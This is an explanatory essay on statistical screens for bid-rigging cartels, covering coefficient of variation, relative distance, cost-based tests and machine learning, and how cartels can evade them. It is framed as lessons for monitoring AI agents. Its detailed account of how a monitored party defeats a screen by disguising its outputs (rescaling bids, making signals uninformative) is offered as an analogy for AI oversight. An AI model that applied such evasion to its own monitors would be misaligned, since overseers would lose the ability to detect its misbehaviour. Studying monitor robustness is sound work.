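# Cartel screens and how they are gamed: lessons for monitoring AI agents

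## Bid rigging and the purpose of a screen

Bid rigging is an agreement among bidders on who will win a contract and at what price. The bidders form a cartel, a secret arrangement among companies that should be competing, and the buyer pays more than it otherwise would. Governments are especially exposed because they buy so much by inviting bids. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) reports that public procurement averages about 12 percent of GDP in both developed and developing countries. A screen is a statistical test that flags suspicious behaviour, often in records of past bids, so that a competition authority (the public body that enforces competition law) knows where to look. A flag does not by itself prove wrongdoing.

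### How a tender works, and how a cartel rigs one

In a first-price sealed-bid tender, a buyer such as a town that wants a road resurfaced publishes a specification and a deadline. Each interested firm submits one price without seeing anyone else's. The town opens the bids, gives the job to the lowest bidder, and pays the price that firm bid. Buyers often also set a reserve price, the most they will pay for the contract.

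A firm that can do the work at a cost of c and bids b earns b − c if it wins and nothing if it loses. Its expected profit is therefore (b − c) × P(b), where P(b) is the chance that b is the lowest bid. Raising b increases the profit from winning but reduces the chance of winning. Suppose the work costs $900,000 and the reserve price is $1.2 million. Against four serious rivals, a bid near the reserve price would almost certainly lose, so the firm might bid about $950,000. If the rivals have promised to let it win, P(b) is close to 1 for any bid up to the reserve price, and the most profitable bid is just under $1.2 million.

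To do this, the members first agree on a winner. The others then either submit cover bids, which are meant to lose and make the winner appear to face competition, or practise bid suppression, which means staying away or withdrawing. The members also need a rule for choosing the winner. During most of the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati, Ohio, let whichever firm already supplied a school district keep it, and the rest bid higher. A one-off construction job often has no obvious incumbent, and Chassang and Kawai argue that a ring is then likely to use another rule, such as rotation, in which members take turns to win. A firm that loses on purpose wants something in return, which can be a future turn, a subcontract or a side payment.

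A bidding ring has to enforce its agreement, since any member could undercut the agreed winner and take the contract. The ring usually threatens cheaters with a price war. Transparency rules often require public buyers to publish past tenders and bids, which unintentionally helps the ring check who kept to the agreement.

Buyers' losses are hard to measure because nobody observes the price that honest bidding would have produced. One rough method is to compare prices during a cartel with prices after it collapses. *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*, by the economists Harrington and Imhof, reports that frozen perch sold for an average of $3.54 a pound during a cartel and $2.97 afterwards. The cartel price was about 19 percent higher, even though costs were slightly lower while the cartel ran. *Measuring Competition in Public Procurement* (Halvorson 2026) gives a larger but looser estimate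 for highways, where the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found signs of cover bidding in at least a third of the contracts it examined, at a cost of about $1.19 billion. Some of those contracts may have been honest, since signs of cover bidding don't prove guilt, but the audit would also have missed any ring that left no signs.

Halvorson also explains that such schemes survive ordinary oversight because contracting officers and auditors review procurements one at a time, and the file for each can look compliant. The pattern appears only across many tenders, firms and years.

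### From a flag to proof

A screen searches for such patterns cheaply. A flag is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that firms broke the law. The pattern may have an innocent cause, such as a jump in the price of asphalt that raises every bid at once. Even where competition is weak, the firms may have made no agreement. They may be watching each other and keeping their prices high without ever communicating, which is called tacit collusion and which most jurisdictions do not treat as a violation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, explains in *Ex Officio Cartel Investigations and the Use of Screens to Detect Cartels* (2013) that a good screen can separate competitive from non-competitive conduct, but only an investigation can establish whether the conduct broke the law. In rare cases, such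 as one the OECD describes in Mexico, statistical evidence has helped to prove the infringement in court.

The standard of proof in the United States is especially high because the Department of Justice prosecutes cartels as crimes and must convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt. The department therefore wants recordings, documents and witnesses, and it opens a criminal investigation only if it reasonably expects to find enough of them.

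According to Harrington and Imhof, screening in the South African cement cartel case gave the authority grounds for a dawn raid, an unannounced search of company premises. The raid prompted cartel members to apply for leniency, and convictions followed.

Leniency is a reduced penalty for a cartel member that confesses and cooperates. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ex Officio Cartel Investigations and the Use of Screens to Detect Cartels* (2013) explains that, under American rules, a qualifying company automatically escapes all criminal sanctions if it comes forward before the Department has other information about the cartel. Its officers, directors and employees are also protected if they cooperate. The first member to confess gets the best terms, so each has to worry that another will confess before it does. Confessions also provide insiders who can testify that an agreement existed,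 which statistics cannot do. Chassang and Kawai call leniency the leading source of legally usable information on American cartels.

But a firm has little reason to confess if it expects never to be caught. The main argument for running screens alongside leniency is that a flag that could never convict anyone may still make confession look prudent. This argument has become stronger as confessions have become rarer. Leniency applications fell by 64 percent worldwide between 2015 and 2020, according to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022). The decline could mean that there are fewer cartels. The OECD doubts this, citing a record 75 or so international cartels uncovered each year between 2010 and 2016, but most of those years came before the decline, so the figure does not rule this out.

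### Structural and behavioural screens

In Harrington and Imhof's terms, structural screening looks for markets where a cartel is more likely to form, and behavioural screening looks for markets where one has formed. A structural screen checks for conditions that make a cartel easier to run, such as few sellers, a standardised product, steady demand and high barriers to entry. A behavioural screen checks firms' conduct, such as their bids, prices or market shares, for traces of a cartel. Harrington and Imhof think the behavioural task is far easier. A market with two sellers and an identical product meets every textbook condition for collusion, yet probably only a small fraction of such markets contain a cartel, and economists do not know enough about what causes one to form.

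Behavioural screens depend on markers. A marker is a measurable pattern, such as unusually close bids, that is more common under collusion than under competition. An authority can use market structure to choose where to apply these screens.

Both kinds of screen can flag an honest party (a false positive) or pass a dishonest one (a false negative). Structural screens tend towards false positives because they flag concentrated industries whether or not anyone is colluding. Behavioural screens are prone to false negatives when an authority uses them in a setting they were not designed for, because they can miss signs of collusion they were not built to detect.

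The damage from false positives depends heavily on how common rigging is. The numbers in the following example are invented because, as the Department of Justice observed in 2013, little is known about the error rates of any of these methods. Suppose an authority screens 10,000 tenders, cartels have rigged 5 percent of them, and the screen flags 80 percent of the rigged tenders and 10 percent of the honest ones.

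| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigged tenders | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Honest tenders | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The screen flags four in five rigged tenders, but about 70 percent of its flags fall on honest tenders because honest tenders are far more common. If cartels had rigged only 1 percent of the tenders, the same screen would produce 80 correct flags and 990 mistaken ones. An authority that raided every flagged firm would spend most of its time investigating innocent firms. It can require several independent signs before it acts, which reduces false positives but usually means missing more cartels.

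### Who screens today

No complete list exists of the authorities that use screens, because many keep theirs quiet for fear that cartels will adjust. Of 27 authorities that answered a survey in 2016, 15 were doing some screening. By late 2022, most of the 16 authorities that sent written contributions to an OECD meeting either used cartel screens or intended to, according to a column by OECD staff on the news site PYMNTS.

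South Korea has one of the longest records of screening for bid rigging. In 2006 its Fair Trade Commission launched BRIAS, an automated system that uses data from the national electronic procurement system to score each contract for the likelihood of rigging. So many contracts scored high that officials struggled to choose among them, which is the base-rate problem in practice. The commission had reworked the system by 2018. According to the OECD, it used BRIAS to investigate and sanction 16 cases between 2007 and 2021, 13 of them in 2018 or later. The total is modest for a national system, but the increase from 2018 is a clear improvement.

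Brazil's competition authority built a tool named Cérebro ("brain"), which combines statistical tests with searches for similar wording and shared file metadata in supposedly separate bids. The authority opened its first investigation based on the tool's findings in 2018, and by 2022 Cérebro was its everyday method for detecting bid rigging. The Swiss Competition Commission, where Imhof works as an economist, has used data from past construction cartels to train machine-learning screens.

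In December 2017 the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority released an app that let buyers screen their own tenders for bid rigging. The app ran twelve tests on a buyer's tender data and combined the results into one suspicion score. Each buyer saw only its own tenders, so there was no central database from which to improve the tests, and critics called the choice and weighting of the tests arbitrary. The authority withdrew the app in January 2020, but that is not evidence that it gave up doing its own screening.

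Turkey is a recent addition to the public list. In late July 2026 Birol Küle, the head of its competition authority, announced that the authority was using AI to scan data from the national procurement agency (Sabah, *Rekabet Kurumu Başkanı Küle'den şirketlere net uyarı*, 27 July 2026). *Kamu İhaleleri Yapay Zekayla Denetleniyor* (Kalaycı, 2026) reports that the work is based on a protocol the two bodies signed in 2024, so the scanning may well have begun before the announcement. Küle said that the system detects cover bids and the dividing up of tenders and regions, and that the firms involved were astonished to be found. In Kalaycı's account he gave neither a number of cases nor an error rate, so his claim is hard to judge. He also warned firms not even to think of colluding.

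The United States was long an exception. In its 2013 paper, the Department of Justice reviewed its screening attempts since 1936, including a long-running scheme for reporting identical bids, and concluded that its methods "did not produce solid leads". It had no plans to try again. Data were expensive to assemble, and the Department did not believe it could compel firms to provide them just for screening. Training procurement officials to notice oddities had worked. In one case, supposedly independent bidders had sent letters containing the same typing error. In another, auditors talking at lunch realised that two suppliers of paintbrush filament to a federal prison had each won half the contracts every year.

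The Department has since changed its mind about investing in data. Since 2019 it has run a Procurement Collusion Strike Force with other agencies, and Richard Powers, then in charge of criminal antitrust enforcement, said it had made data analytics a priority, the news site Executive Gov reported. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) credits the strike force with more than 85 convictions and lists a Data Analytics Project among its tools. The convictions do not show that screens have begun to produce leads, because the strike force also relies on trained officials and inspectors general. According to Squire Patton Boggs's *Government Contractors Beware DOJ Antitrust Division Doubles Down on Procurement Bid Rigging*, the Department spoke of a "surge" of leads in connection with its new whistleblower programme. There is still no clear public counterexample to the Department's 2013 verdict on the results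 of screens.

One of its reasons in 2013 was that effective cartels could foil the tools. A US government committee had raised the same worry in 1983, when it proposed a screen based on the distribution of bids and warned that bidders "might arrange to have future bids fall outside" the screen's criteria. Harrington and Imhof are more hopeful. They expect strategic cartels to weaken most screens without disabling them, because a cartel that wanted to minimise its chance of detection would have to leave prices where they were, which would defeat its purpose.

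In the invented example, suppose cartels learn to pass the screen, and it now flags 20 percent of rigged tenders instead of 80. Correct flags drop from 400 to 100 while the 950 mistaken ones remain, so the total falls from 1,350 to 1,050. The total would fall by almost the same amount if three-quarters of the rigging had stopped, and the authority could not tell from the count alone whether the screen was deterring cartels or missing them. This raises the question of what happens to a screen once the screened party responds to it. Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, face the same question when they check an agent for misbehaviour and then train or select it on the result.

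## How the main statistical screens work

Some screens are harder for a cartel to pass than others, depending on what they measure. The simplest use only the bids in a tender and measure how spread out they are. More demanding tests also use data on firms' costs to check whether bids follow costs as they would under competition. More recently, economists have combined many simple screens in machine-learning models, which learn from past cartels how much weight to give each screen.

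### The variance screen

Cartel prices tend to move less than competitive ones. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb, Geweke and Taylor (2006) studied the frozen perch cartel described earlier. *Screening for Bid-rigging* (Imhof, Karagök and Rutz, 2017) reports that the standard deviation of prices, which measures how far they typically lie from their average, rose by more than 250 percent when that cartel collapsed. The price itself changed far less, which makes the standard deviation an attractive marker of collusion.

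Economists have offered two explanations for steady cartel prices. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2004) assume that each firm knows its own costs but not those of the others. To give each job to the firm with the lowest costs, members would have to tell one another their costs, and each would have a reason to lie. A fixed price avoids that problem. Harrington and Chen (2006) assume instead that buyers grow suspicious of odd price changes, so the cartel passes on only part of any change in its costs. Imhof and colleagues think that theory has yet to explain the pattern convincingly. If Harrington and Chen are right, cartels keep prices steady to avoid suspicion from buyers, and the variance screen works on those that had not considered statistical detection.

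The screen's record on prices over time is mixed. Researchers found that lysine prices varied significantly less while the cartel ran, but could not confirm the same pattern for the citric acid cartel. Low variance can also come from weak competition without any agreement. A study of petrol prices in the Canary Islands found that prices were higher and steadier where competition was weaker, but found no clear evidence of collusion.

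For bid rigging, economists usually measure the spread of the bids within one tender, using the coefficient of variation (CV):

CV = s ÷ m

Here m is the mean of the bids and s is their standard deviation. Take competitive bids of 100, 104, 109, 115 and 122, in thousands of dollars. Their mean is 110, and they differ from it by −10, −6, −1, 5 and 12. The squares of these differences add up to 306. Dividing by four (one less than the number of bids) and taking the square root gives s = 8.7, so the CV is 8.7 ÷ 110, or about 8 percent. Suppose a ring instead submits 118, 122, 123, 124 and 125. The mean is 122.4, s is 2.7, and the CV is about 2.2 percent. Because the CV is a ratio, an investigator can use it to compare bids for a small repair job with bids for a large new road.

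*Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels* (Huber and Imhof, 2018) explains why collusion should lower the CV. Ring members avoid low bids because they want a high price, and they avoid very high bids because the buyer has some idea of what the job should cost. The bids bunch together at a higher level, so s falls while m rises. In the paper's data on four Swiss construction cartels, the average CV was 3.5 percent while the cartels ran and 7.9 percent afterwards. But the two groups overlap too widely for any cut-off to separate them cleanly. Some rigged tenders had a CV above 13 percent, and some competitive ones had a CV below 2 percent.

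### Relative distance

A ring that submits cover bids also has to make sure the agreed firm wins. Buyers often consider quality and references as well as price, so a cover bid just above the agreed winner's could take the contract by accident. Witnesses in Swiss cases said that members usually kept the winning bid 3 to 5 percent below the next one. The losers have little reason to bid very differently from each other, and none wants to look overpriced to the buyer. Their bids therefore cluster together, with a gap between them and the winning bid. Economists call the resulting shortage of losing bids very close to the winning one "missing bids".

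Imhof and colleagues measure the gap against the cluster:

relative distance = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) ÷ standard deviation of the losing bids

In the competitive tender, the gap is 104 − 100 = 4 and the four losing bids have a standard deviation of 7.8, so the relative distance is about 0.5. In the rigged tender, the gap is also 4, but the losing bids have a standard deviation of only 1.3, so the relative distance is about 3.1. The gap alone doesn't distinguish these two tenders, and it also differs little between real rigged and competitive tenders. Huber and Imhof found that the gap averaged 4.0 percent of the lowest bid in rigged tenders and 4.9 percent in competitive ones, while the relative distance averaged 2.7 in rigged tenders and 0.8 in competitive ones.

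Both measures work best when every bidder belongs to the ring. Suppose an honest outsider with high costs joins the rigged tender and bids 135. The outsider loses and the ring still gets its price, but the bids now look much more competitive.

| | Competitive | Rigged | Rigged, with an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids | 100, 104, 109, 115, 122 | 118, 122, 123, 124, 125 | 118, 122, 123, 124, 125, 135 |
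| CV | 8.0% | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Gap between the two lowest bids | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of losing bids | 7.8 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Relative distance | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

### The See-Gaster case

The Swiss Competition Commission opened an investigation based on these two measures. It had relied on informants and leniency applicants to find cartels, and in 2008 it began a project to detect them itself. It wanted a method that used only data public buyers already held, because asking firms for information would have alerted them and given them a chance to destroy evidence.

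Without a tip-off, Imhof and colleagues obtained the bids for 282 road-construction tenders that one canton held between 2004 and 2010. The tenders were worth about 216 million Swiss francs, and 138 firms took part. Neither measure, plotted over time, showed a period when a cartel seemed to be operating. This would be expected if a ring rigged tenders in only part of the canton.

The economists flagged only individual tenders that failed both tests, because a flag could lead to raids on innocent firms. They set the cut-offs at a CV of 6 percent or less and a relative distance above 1. Six percent was the average CV of the rigged tenders in an earlier Swiss cartel, in the canton of Aargau. The screen flagged 80 tenders. Much stricter cut-offs reduced the number to 38, but the same 17 firms bid most often on the flagged tenders in both cases.

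The next step was to find which of the 17 firms often bid on the same flagged tenders. For instance, one firm had bid on 17 flagged tenders, and a second had bid on 16 of those. Comparing these overlaps identified a group of six firms. Mapping the group's flagged tenders showed that they were concentrated in one region, which hills partly cut off from the rest of the canton. Members of the group had won 19 of the 21 flagged tenders there.

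Last came a test for taking turns. The economists rescaled the bids in each tender so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1:

rescaled bid = (bid − lowest bid) ÷ (highest bid − lowest bid)

On this scale, the second-lowest bid is 0.18 in the competitive example and 0.57 in the rigged one. They then plotted the suspects' bids against each other, two firms at a time. If two firms are competing, both should sometimes bid low in the same tender. Among the suspects this almost never happened, and losing bids were rarely much below 0.4. The firms in each pair also lost to each other about equally often, as if they were returning favors.

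The low CVs might have had an innocent cause. About four-fifths of the flagged tenders were open only to firms the buyer had invited, and having fewer bidders could change the pattern of bids. The economists checked this by removing the 80 flagged tenders, and found that the CV of the remaining invited tenders no longer differed significantly from that of the open ones. This check is weaker than it sounds, because it removes the tenders that created most of the difference. The overlaps, the map and the turn-taking are more persuasive evidence.

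The Commission opened its investigation in 2013, found proof in its searches, and sanctioned eight firms in 2016. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) describes what the Commission found in the See-Gaster region. Members met once or twice a month and circulated a table of upcoming contracts. Each firm marked jobs it wanted with one star and jobs it wanted badly with two. Firms due to lose raised their bids to at least 2 or 3 percent above the winner's. The Commission proved that the ring had tried to rig at least 200 contracts. The sanctions came to more than 5 million francs, and four of the firms appealed.

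This is strong evidence that a screen can find a cartel nobody has reported. But the screen missed two of the eight members, one because it had not bid on the canton's tenders and the other because it was too small to appear often. The cartel had also stopped in June 2009, after the Commission raided firms in Aargau, so the screen found a cartel that had ended four years before the investigation opened. Its members had little chance to prepare for the screen because, as far as Imhof and colleagues knew, nobody had yet proposed relative distance as a specific measure.

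Wallimann and colleagues later applied the original cut-offs to See-Gaster and to a second cartel, in the canton of Graubünden, using records that identified the rigged tenders. The cut-offs flagged only 33 percent of rigged tenders in which every bidder belonged to the ring, and between 9 and 15 percent of those in which outsiders also bid. A screen this weak can still expose a ring that rigs many tenders. If each rigged tender has a one-in-three chance of being flagged, and the chances are independent, a ring that rigs ten tenders has less than a 2 percent chance of escaping every flag. In practice the chances are not independent, because a ring whose bidding habits pass the screen once will probably pass it again.

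The figure was low mainly because the cut-offs came from earlier cartels and did not suit later ones. When Wallimann and colleagues chose new cut-offs to fit the data, the same two measures correctly classified about 82 percent of the tenders without outsiders.

### Tests against costs

A low CV may only mean that the bidders have similar costs. Another family of tests tries to rule this out by estimating what a competitive firm with the same costs would bid. *Detecting Cartels* (Harrington 2004) traces the approach to the economists Porter and Zona, who compared suspected colluders' bids with a competitive benchmark for highway contracts (1993) and Ohio school milk (1999). Unlike a firm that means to win, one that means to lose can ignore its costs, such as the distance its trucks must travel.

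Bajari and Ye (2003) turned this idea into two tests that do not require a suspect. They used 138 road-maintenance contracts awarded in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998, for which engineers had estimated the cost of each job. For each of the 11 main firms they estimated an equation of this form:

bid ÷ engineers' estimate = β₀ + β₁ × distance to the job + β₂ × share of capacity in use + β₃ × largest spare capacity among rivals + β₄ × distance of the nearest rival + β₅ × firm's share of work in the state + residual

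Each firm has its own values of β₁ to β₅, which show how strongly its bids respond to each factor. The residual is the part of a bid that the equation cannot explain. The estimates mostly made sense. Firms bid higher when the job was far away, when they were busy and when their nearest rival was also far from the job.

The first test is for conditional independence, meaning that one firm's bid does not help predict another's once costs are accounted for. Suppose the equation predicts a bid of 1.00 times the engineers' estimate from firm A and 1.05 from firm B. On one job they bid 1.10 and 1.15, each 0.10 above its prediction. On the next they bid 0.95 and 1.00, each 0.05 below. If this keeps happening, A's residual predicts B's. Honest firms that prepared their bids separately should not produce this pattern, but a ring that sets each cover bid a few percent above the winner's would. The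 test checks whether the correlation between the two firms' residuals is zero.

The second test is for exchangeability, which means that firms with the same costs and the same rivals bid in the same way. Under competition, an extra ten miles from the job should raise every firm's bid by the same amount, so β₁ and each of the other coefficients should be the same for A and B. If B is only covering for A, B's distance from the job may not affect its bid.

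Bajari and Ye tested the 23 pairs of firms that had met in at least four tenders and rejected independence for four pairs. Three of those pairs met too rarely for collusion to seem worthwhile, which left firms 2 and 4. Bajari and Ye also rejected exchangeability for firms 2 and 5, and for all 11 firms tested together. These suspicions had some outside support. In the late 1980s a bid-rigging case against firm 2 had ended in a prison sentence, and firms 4 and 5 had paid damages for colluding with it.

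That history predates the bids that Bajari and Ye tested, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Their first test also left only one suspicious pair, and at the 5 percent significance level they used, 23 tests on honest firms would produce about one rejection by chance.

Failing these tests also does not prove collusion. If two firms buy asphalt from the same plant and the equation leaves out the plant's prices, their residuals will rise and fall together even if the firms are honest. Passing them proves even less because, as Harrington points out, a ring satisfies both tests if its members scale up their competitive bids in proportion. Wallimann and colleagues cite an application to the Ticino cartel, another Swiss case, in which the tests failed to flag many pairs of colluding firms. Authorities also rarely have the data the tests require and cannot easily collect it in secret.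 For these reasons, Harrington treats methods that control for costs mainly as a way to verify an existing suspicion.

### Combining screens by machine learning

Several screens together should catch more cartel habits than one screen alone. Huber and Imhof calculated a set of simple screens, including the CV and relative distance, for 483 Swiss tenders. Four cartels had rigged 300 of them, and the other 183 came from the years after those cartels collapsed. They split the tenders at random 100 times, each time training two models on three-quarters of the tenders and testing them on the rest. One model was a lasso, a form of regression that drops predictors of little use, and the other was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several methods.

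Each model estimates the probability that a tender is rigged, and the user sets the threshold for flagging it. Raising the threshold flags fewer honest bidders but misses more rigged tenders.

| Model and threshold | Rigged tenders flagged | Competitive tenders passed |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso, 0.5 | 91% | 69% |
| Ensemble, 0.5 | 88% | 76% |
| Lasso, 0.7 | 77% | 85% |
| Ensemble, 0.7 | 80% | 86% |

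Huber and Imhof recommend a threshold of 0.7. Even at that threshold, a model with the ensemble's rates would flag 400 rigged tenders and 1,330 honest ones in the earlier invented example of 10,000 tenders. The most useful predictors were the CV and a variant of relative distance that divides the gap by the average difference between neighbouring losing bids. This variant equals 0.7 and 4 in the two worked examples.

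In Huber and Imhof's data, every bidder in a rigged tender belonged to the ring. Wallimann and colleagues studied the harder case where outsiders also bid. They calculated each screen for every possible group of three or four bids in a tender, then gave the model the mean, median, highest and lowest values. The example with the outsider has 15 groups of four. The bids of 122, 123, 124 and 125 have the lowest CV, about 1 percent, which makes the ring visible again. The gain is limited because honest tenders can also contain a few bids that are close by chance. On real tenders with outsiders, the share classified correctly rose from 61–77 percent to 67–84 percent, partly because the model also used contract size and the number of bidders.

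*Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) classifies groups of firms instead of tenders. Imhof and Wallimann took every set of three firms that had bid together at least three times and summarised the screens across all the tenders those firms shared. This gives the model more evidence about each group. They tested four methods in Okinawa, Japan; Switzerland; and Turin, Italy.

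| | Okinawa | Switzerland | Turin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups classified correctly | 92–95% | 87–91% | 85–90% |
| Typical CV, colluding groups | 1.1% | 3.4% | 10.1% |
| Typical CV, competitive groups | 3.2% | 6.8% | 30.7% |

In each place, the best method correctly classified at least 90 percent of the colluding groups and at least 90 percent of the competitive ones. These rates may be somewhat too high, because the random split could put one group in the training data and another that shares two of its three firms in the test data. Collusion lowered the CV by a factor of two or three everywhere, but the CV under competition differed greatly from place to place. The CV half of the See-Gaster screen would flag a typical competitive group in Okinawa and miss a typical colluding group in Turin. (Turin's figures are not strictly comparable, since firms there bid a discount from a reserve price.)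 A model therefore has to learn what is normal in each market.

Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Public procurement cartels*. They collected court and competition authority records of 73 cartels in seven European countries and matched them to about 15,600 contracts. Most of these countries do not publish losing bids, so the researchers could not calculate the CV or relative distance. Instead, they used cruder signs, such as the number of bids, the use of subcontractors, and how far the first digits of prices departed from Benford's law, a pattern common in naturally occurring numbers.

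When they trained and tested a model on a single cartel, as much earlier work had done, it was right 93 to 97 percent of the time. They then made the test harder in stages. The results below are for a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The last column gives the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen cartel contract above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

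| What the model had not seen in training | Accuracy | Honest contracts flagged | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some contracts, from cartels it knew | 84% | 12% | 0.90 |
| Whole cartels | 72% | 43% | 0.66 |
| Whole countries | 69% | 20% | 0.58 |

An authority looking for unknown cartels is in the situation shown in the second or third row of the table. The 72 percent accuracy is less impressive than it seems, because calling every contract honest would have been right for 58 percent of the data. In a new country, the model ranked contracts only slightly better than chance. The other methods tested did about as well.

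Fazekas and colleagues also applied their model to 3.3 million contracts and concluded that firms engaged in potentially collusive behaviour had won about a third of them. The model gave about 41 percent of the contracts a score above one half. That is close to the share of honest contracts it flagged when tested on unfamiliar cartels, so the result is weak evidence of how common collusion is.

### Why past accuracy is a poor guide

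All of these error rates come from cartels that authorities caught. Fazekas and colleagues acknowledge that sophisticated cartels may be missing from their data, which could inflate a screen's measured detection rate. Suppose there are 50 careless cartels and 50 careful ones, and a screen detects 90 percent of the careless and 10 percent of the careful. It detects half of all the cartels. But if authorities have caught only 25 careless cartels and one careful one, a test on those 26 would show a detection rate of about 87 percent.

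Few of the cartels in these samples can have known how anyone would test their bids. Their cover bids were close together because that was convenient, but a ring can spread out its losing bids without changing the winning one. Testing a model on data it has not seen shows whether it has learned more than the details of its training cases. It does not show whether the model would detect a cartel that was trying to evade it, because the new cases also come from cartels that bid without regard to the model.

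Wallimann and colleagues provide some evidence that a screen can become less accurate when bidders react. They first simulated outsiders by adding honest-looking bids to rigged tenders from the Ticino cartel. Their method classified 77 to 86 percent of these tenders correctly, and adding more outsiders did not reduce its accuracy. In the real tenders from See-Gaster and Graubünden, accuracy fell by 16 or 17 percentage points as the share of outsiders rose. They attribute this drop to real rings noticing the outsiders and sometimes bidding more competitively, which the simulated rings could not do. The See-Gaster ring did discuss which contracts to leave open to competition. The ring was responding to rivals rather than to a screen, but the simulation still overstated the method's accuracy by leaving out that response.

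The same uncertainty affects any screen in use. In *On suspicious tracks*, Wallimann and Sticher (2023) trained models on past Swiss cartels, where the models were correct about 80 percent of the time. They then applied the models to 1,818 tenders held by the Swiss Federal Railways and flagged between 2.6 and 10.9 percent, depending on the method and threshold. Huber and Imhof's models flagged at least 14 percent of honest tenders at the thresholds in the table above. The low share might mean that railway contractors compete, or that they collude in a way the older cartels did not, and the models cannot distinguish the two.

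Fazekas and colleagues expect accuracy to drift as firms adapt, and recommend retraining the models on new cases. They argue that a model with many indicators is hard to evade, and that adapting would often force a cartel to accept lower prices or meet more often. But retraining depends on correct labels. For examples of honest bidding, they train their model on contracts that convicted firms won after the authorities had exposed them, assuming that the collusion had stopped. If some of those firms kept colluding more carefully, the researchers would be training the model to classify careful collusion as competition.

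## What it costs a cartel to pass a screen

A cartel that knows about a screen can change its bids. Whether it does so depends largely on how much profit, stability or secrecy it would have to give up to look competitive. Its profit falls if it has to charge less or lose contracts it could have won. It becomes less stable if the competitive-looking bids make it easier for members to cheat one another, and less secret if the disguise takes extra meetings, payments or people. If passing requires almost no sacrifice, the screen works only on cartels that don't know about it or don't bother to change their bids. If the cartel has to charge less to pass, however, the buyer benefits even when the cartel goes undetected.

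### Rescaled bids

The coefficient of variation (CV) and the relative distance are among the easiest screens to pass. Suppose all five firms that bid competitively in the earlier example join a ring. Each works out its competitive bid and multiplies it by 1.18.

| | Competitive | Careless ring | Rescaling ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids | 100, 104, 109, 115, 122 | 118, 122, 123, 124, 125 | 118, 122.7, 128.6, 135.7, 144 |
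| Price the buyer pays | 100 | 118 | 118 |
| CV | 8.0% | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Relative distance | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.5 |

The buyer pays 118 to either ring, but only the careless ring's bids look suspicious. The careful ring multiplies every bid by 1.18, which raises both the mean and the standard deviation by 18 percent and leaves their ratio unchanged. The gap between the two lowest bids and the spread of the losing bids also rise by 18 percent, so the ratio between them, the relative distance, stays the same.

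Tests that adjust for costs do no better. When the ring multiplies every honest bid by 1.18, it adds the constant log 1.18 to every log bid, so log bids that were independent stay independent. The firms also remain exchangeable, because the amount that an extra ten miles to the job adds to a bid rises by 18 percent for every firm.

Bajari and Ye themselves describe this trick in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (2003), with a factor of 1.1 and a ring that includes every bidder. They also prove that if a set of bids meets all their conditions for competition, there is always a set of costs that would have led honest firms to make the same bids. For the rescaling ring, those costs are 18 percent above the real ones, so bids alone cannot distinguish the ring from honest firms with higher costs. Harrington extends the point to a test of whether the factors that determine the lowest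 bid also determine the order of the rest, since rescaling does not change the order. In general, a ring can pass any test of how bids relate to one another if it starts from competitive bids and raises them in a way that preserves those relations.

The price is still too high, but an authority needs outside knowledge of costs to see that. Bajari and Ye asked two veterans of the road-maintenance trade what profit margins were plausible. Collusion would have implied far higher margins than the two believed plausible, so Bajari and Ye concluded that the firms were probably competing. An authority can also compare bids with engineers' estimates. In the same data, the winning bid averaged almost exactly the engineers' estimate, with a standard deviation of about 16 percent. An 18 percent overcharge would be easy to miss in one tender but obvious in the average of a hundred, unless the engineers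 had based their estimates on rigged prices.

A ring that rescales its bids has to use the same factor on every job. If it uses 1.05 on one job and 1.30 on the next, its members' bids rise and fall together and may fail the independence test. With a fixed factor, the ring charges less on some jobs than the buyer would have paid. The firm with the lowest costs also wins each job, so members who want equal shares need side payments, which can leave records.

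To submit genuine losing bids, each loser must also prepare an estimate for a job it won't get. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2024) cites research that puts the cost of preparing a bid at about 2.2 to 3.9 percent of the engineer's estimate. Four losers would together spend 9 to 16 percent, at least half of what an 18 percent overcharge brings in. Honest firms bear this expense too, but a careless ring avoids it, and a careful ring can avoid most of it by making up losing bids that look honest.

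### Lacasse's model

Lacasse (1995), in *Bid Rigging and the Threat of Government Prosecution*, models how bidders in a single sealed-bid auction would behave if they expected a legal authority to study their bids. The bidders first decide whether to form a ring, knowing that the authority may prosecute them, and then they bid. The authority sees the bids and decides whether to pay for an investigation. Lacasse's bidders are buyers, so their ring wants a low price. In a tender, where the bidders are sellers, the same reasoning applies with high and low reversed, and the rest of this account describes the tender version.

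In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy, the losing bids carry no information about whether a ring exists. The ring's profit depends on the winning bid. It can put the losing bids anywhere above that without losing a cent. If bunched losing bids made an investigation more likely, the ring would stop bunching them and copy the bids that honest losers make. It would do the same with any other pattern the authority looked for, until there was nothing left to find. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

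odds of a ring after seeing the bids = odds before × W × L

Here W is how many times as likely the winning bid is under a ring as under competition, and L is the same ratio for the losing bids, given the winning one. Suppose the odds of a ring are 1 to 4 before any bids are seen, and a winning bid of 118 is three times as likely under a ring (W = 3). If a careless ring submits losing bids that are ten times as likely under a ring as under competition (L = 10), the odds rise to 30 to 4, a probability of 88 percent. Lacasse's ring chooses its losing bids so that L = 1, and the odds rise only to 3 to 4, or 43 percent.

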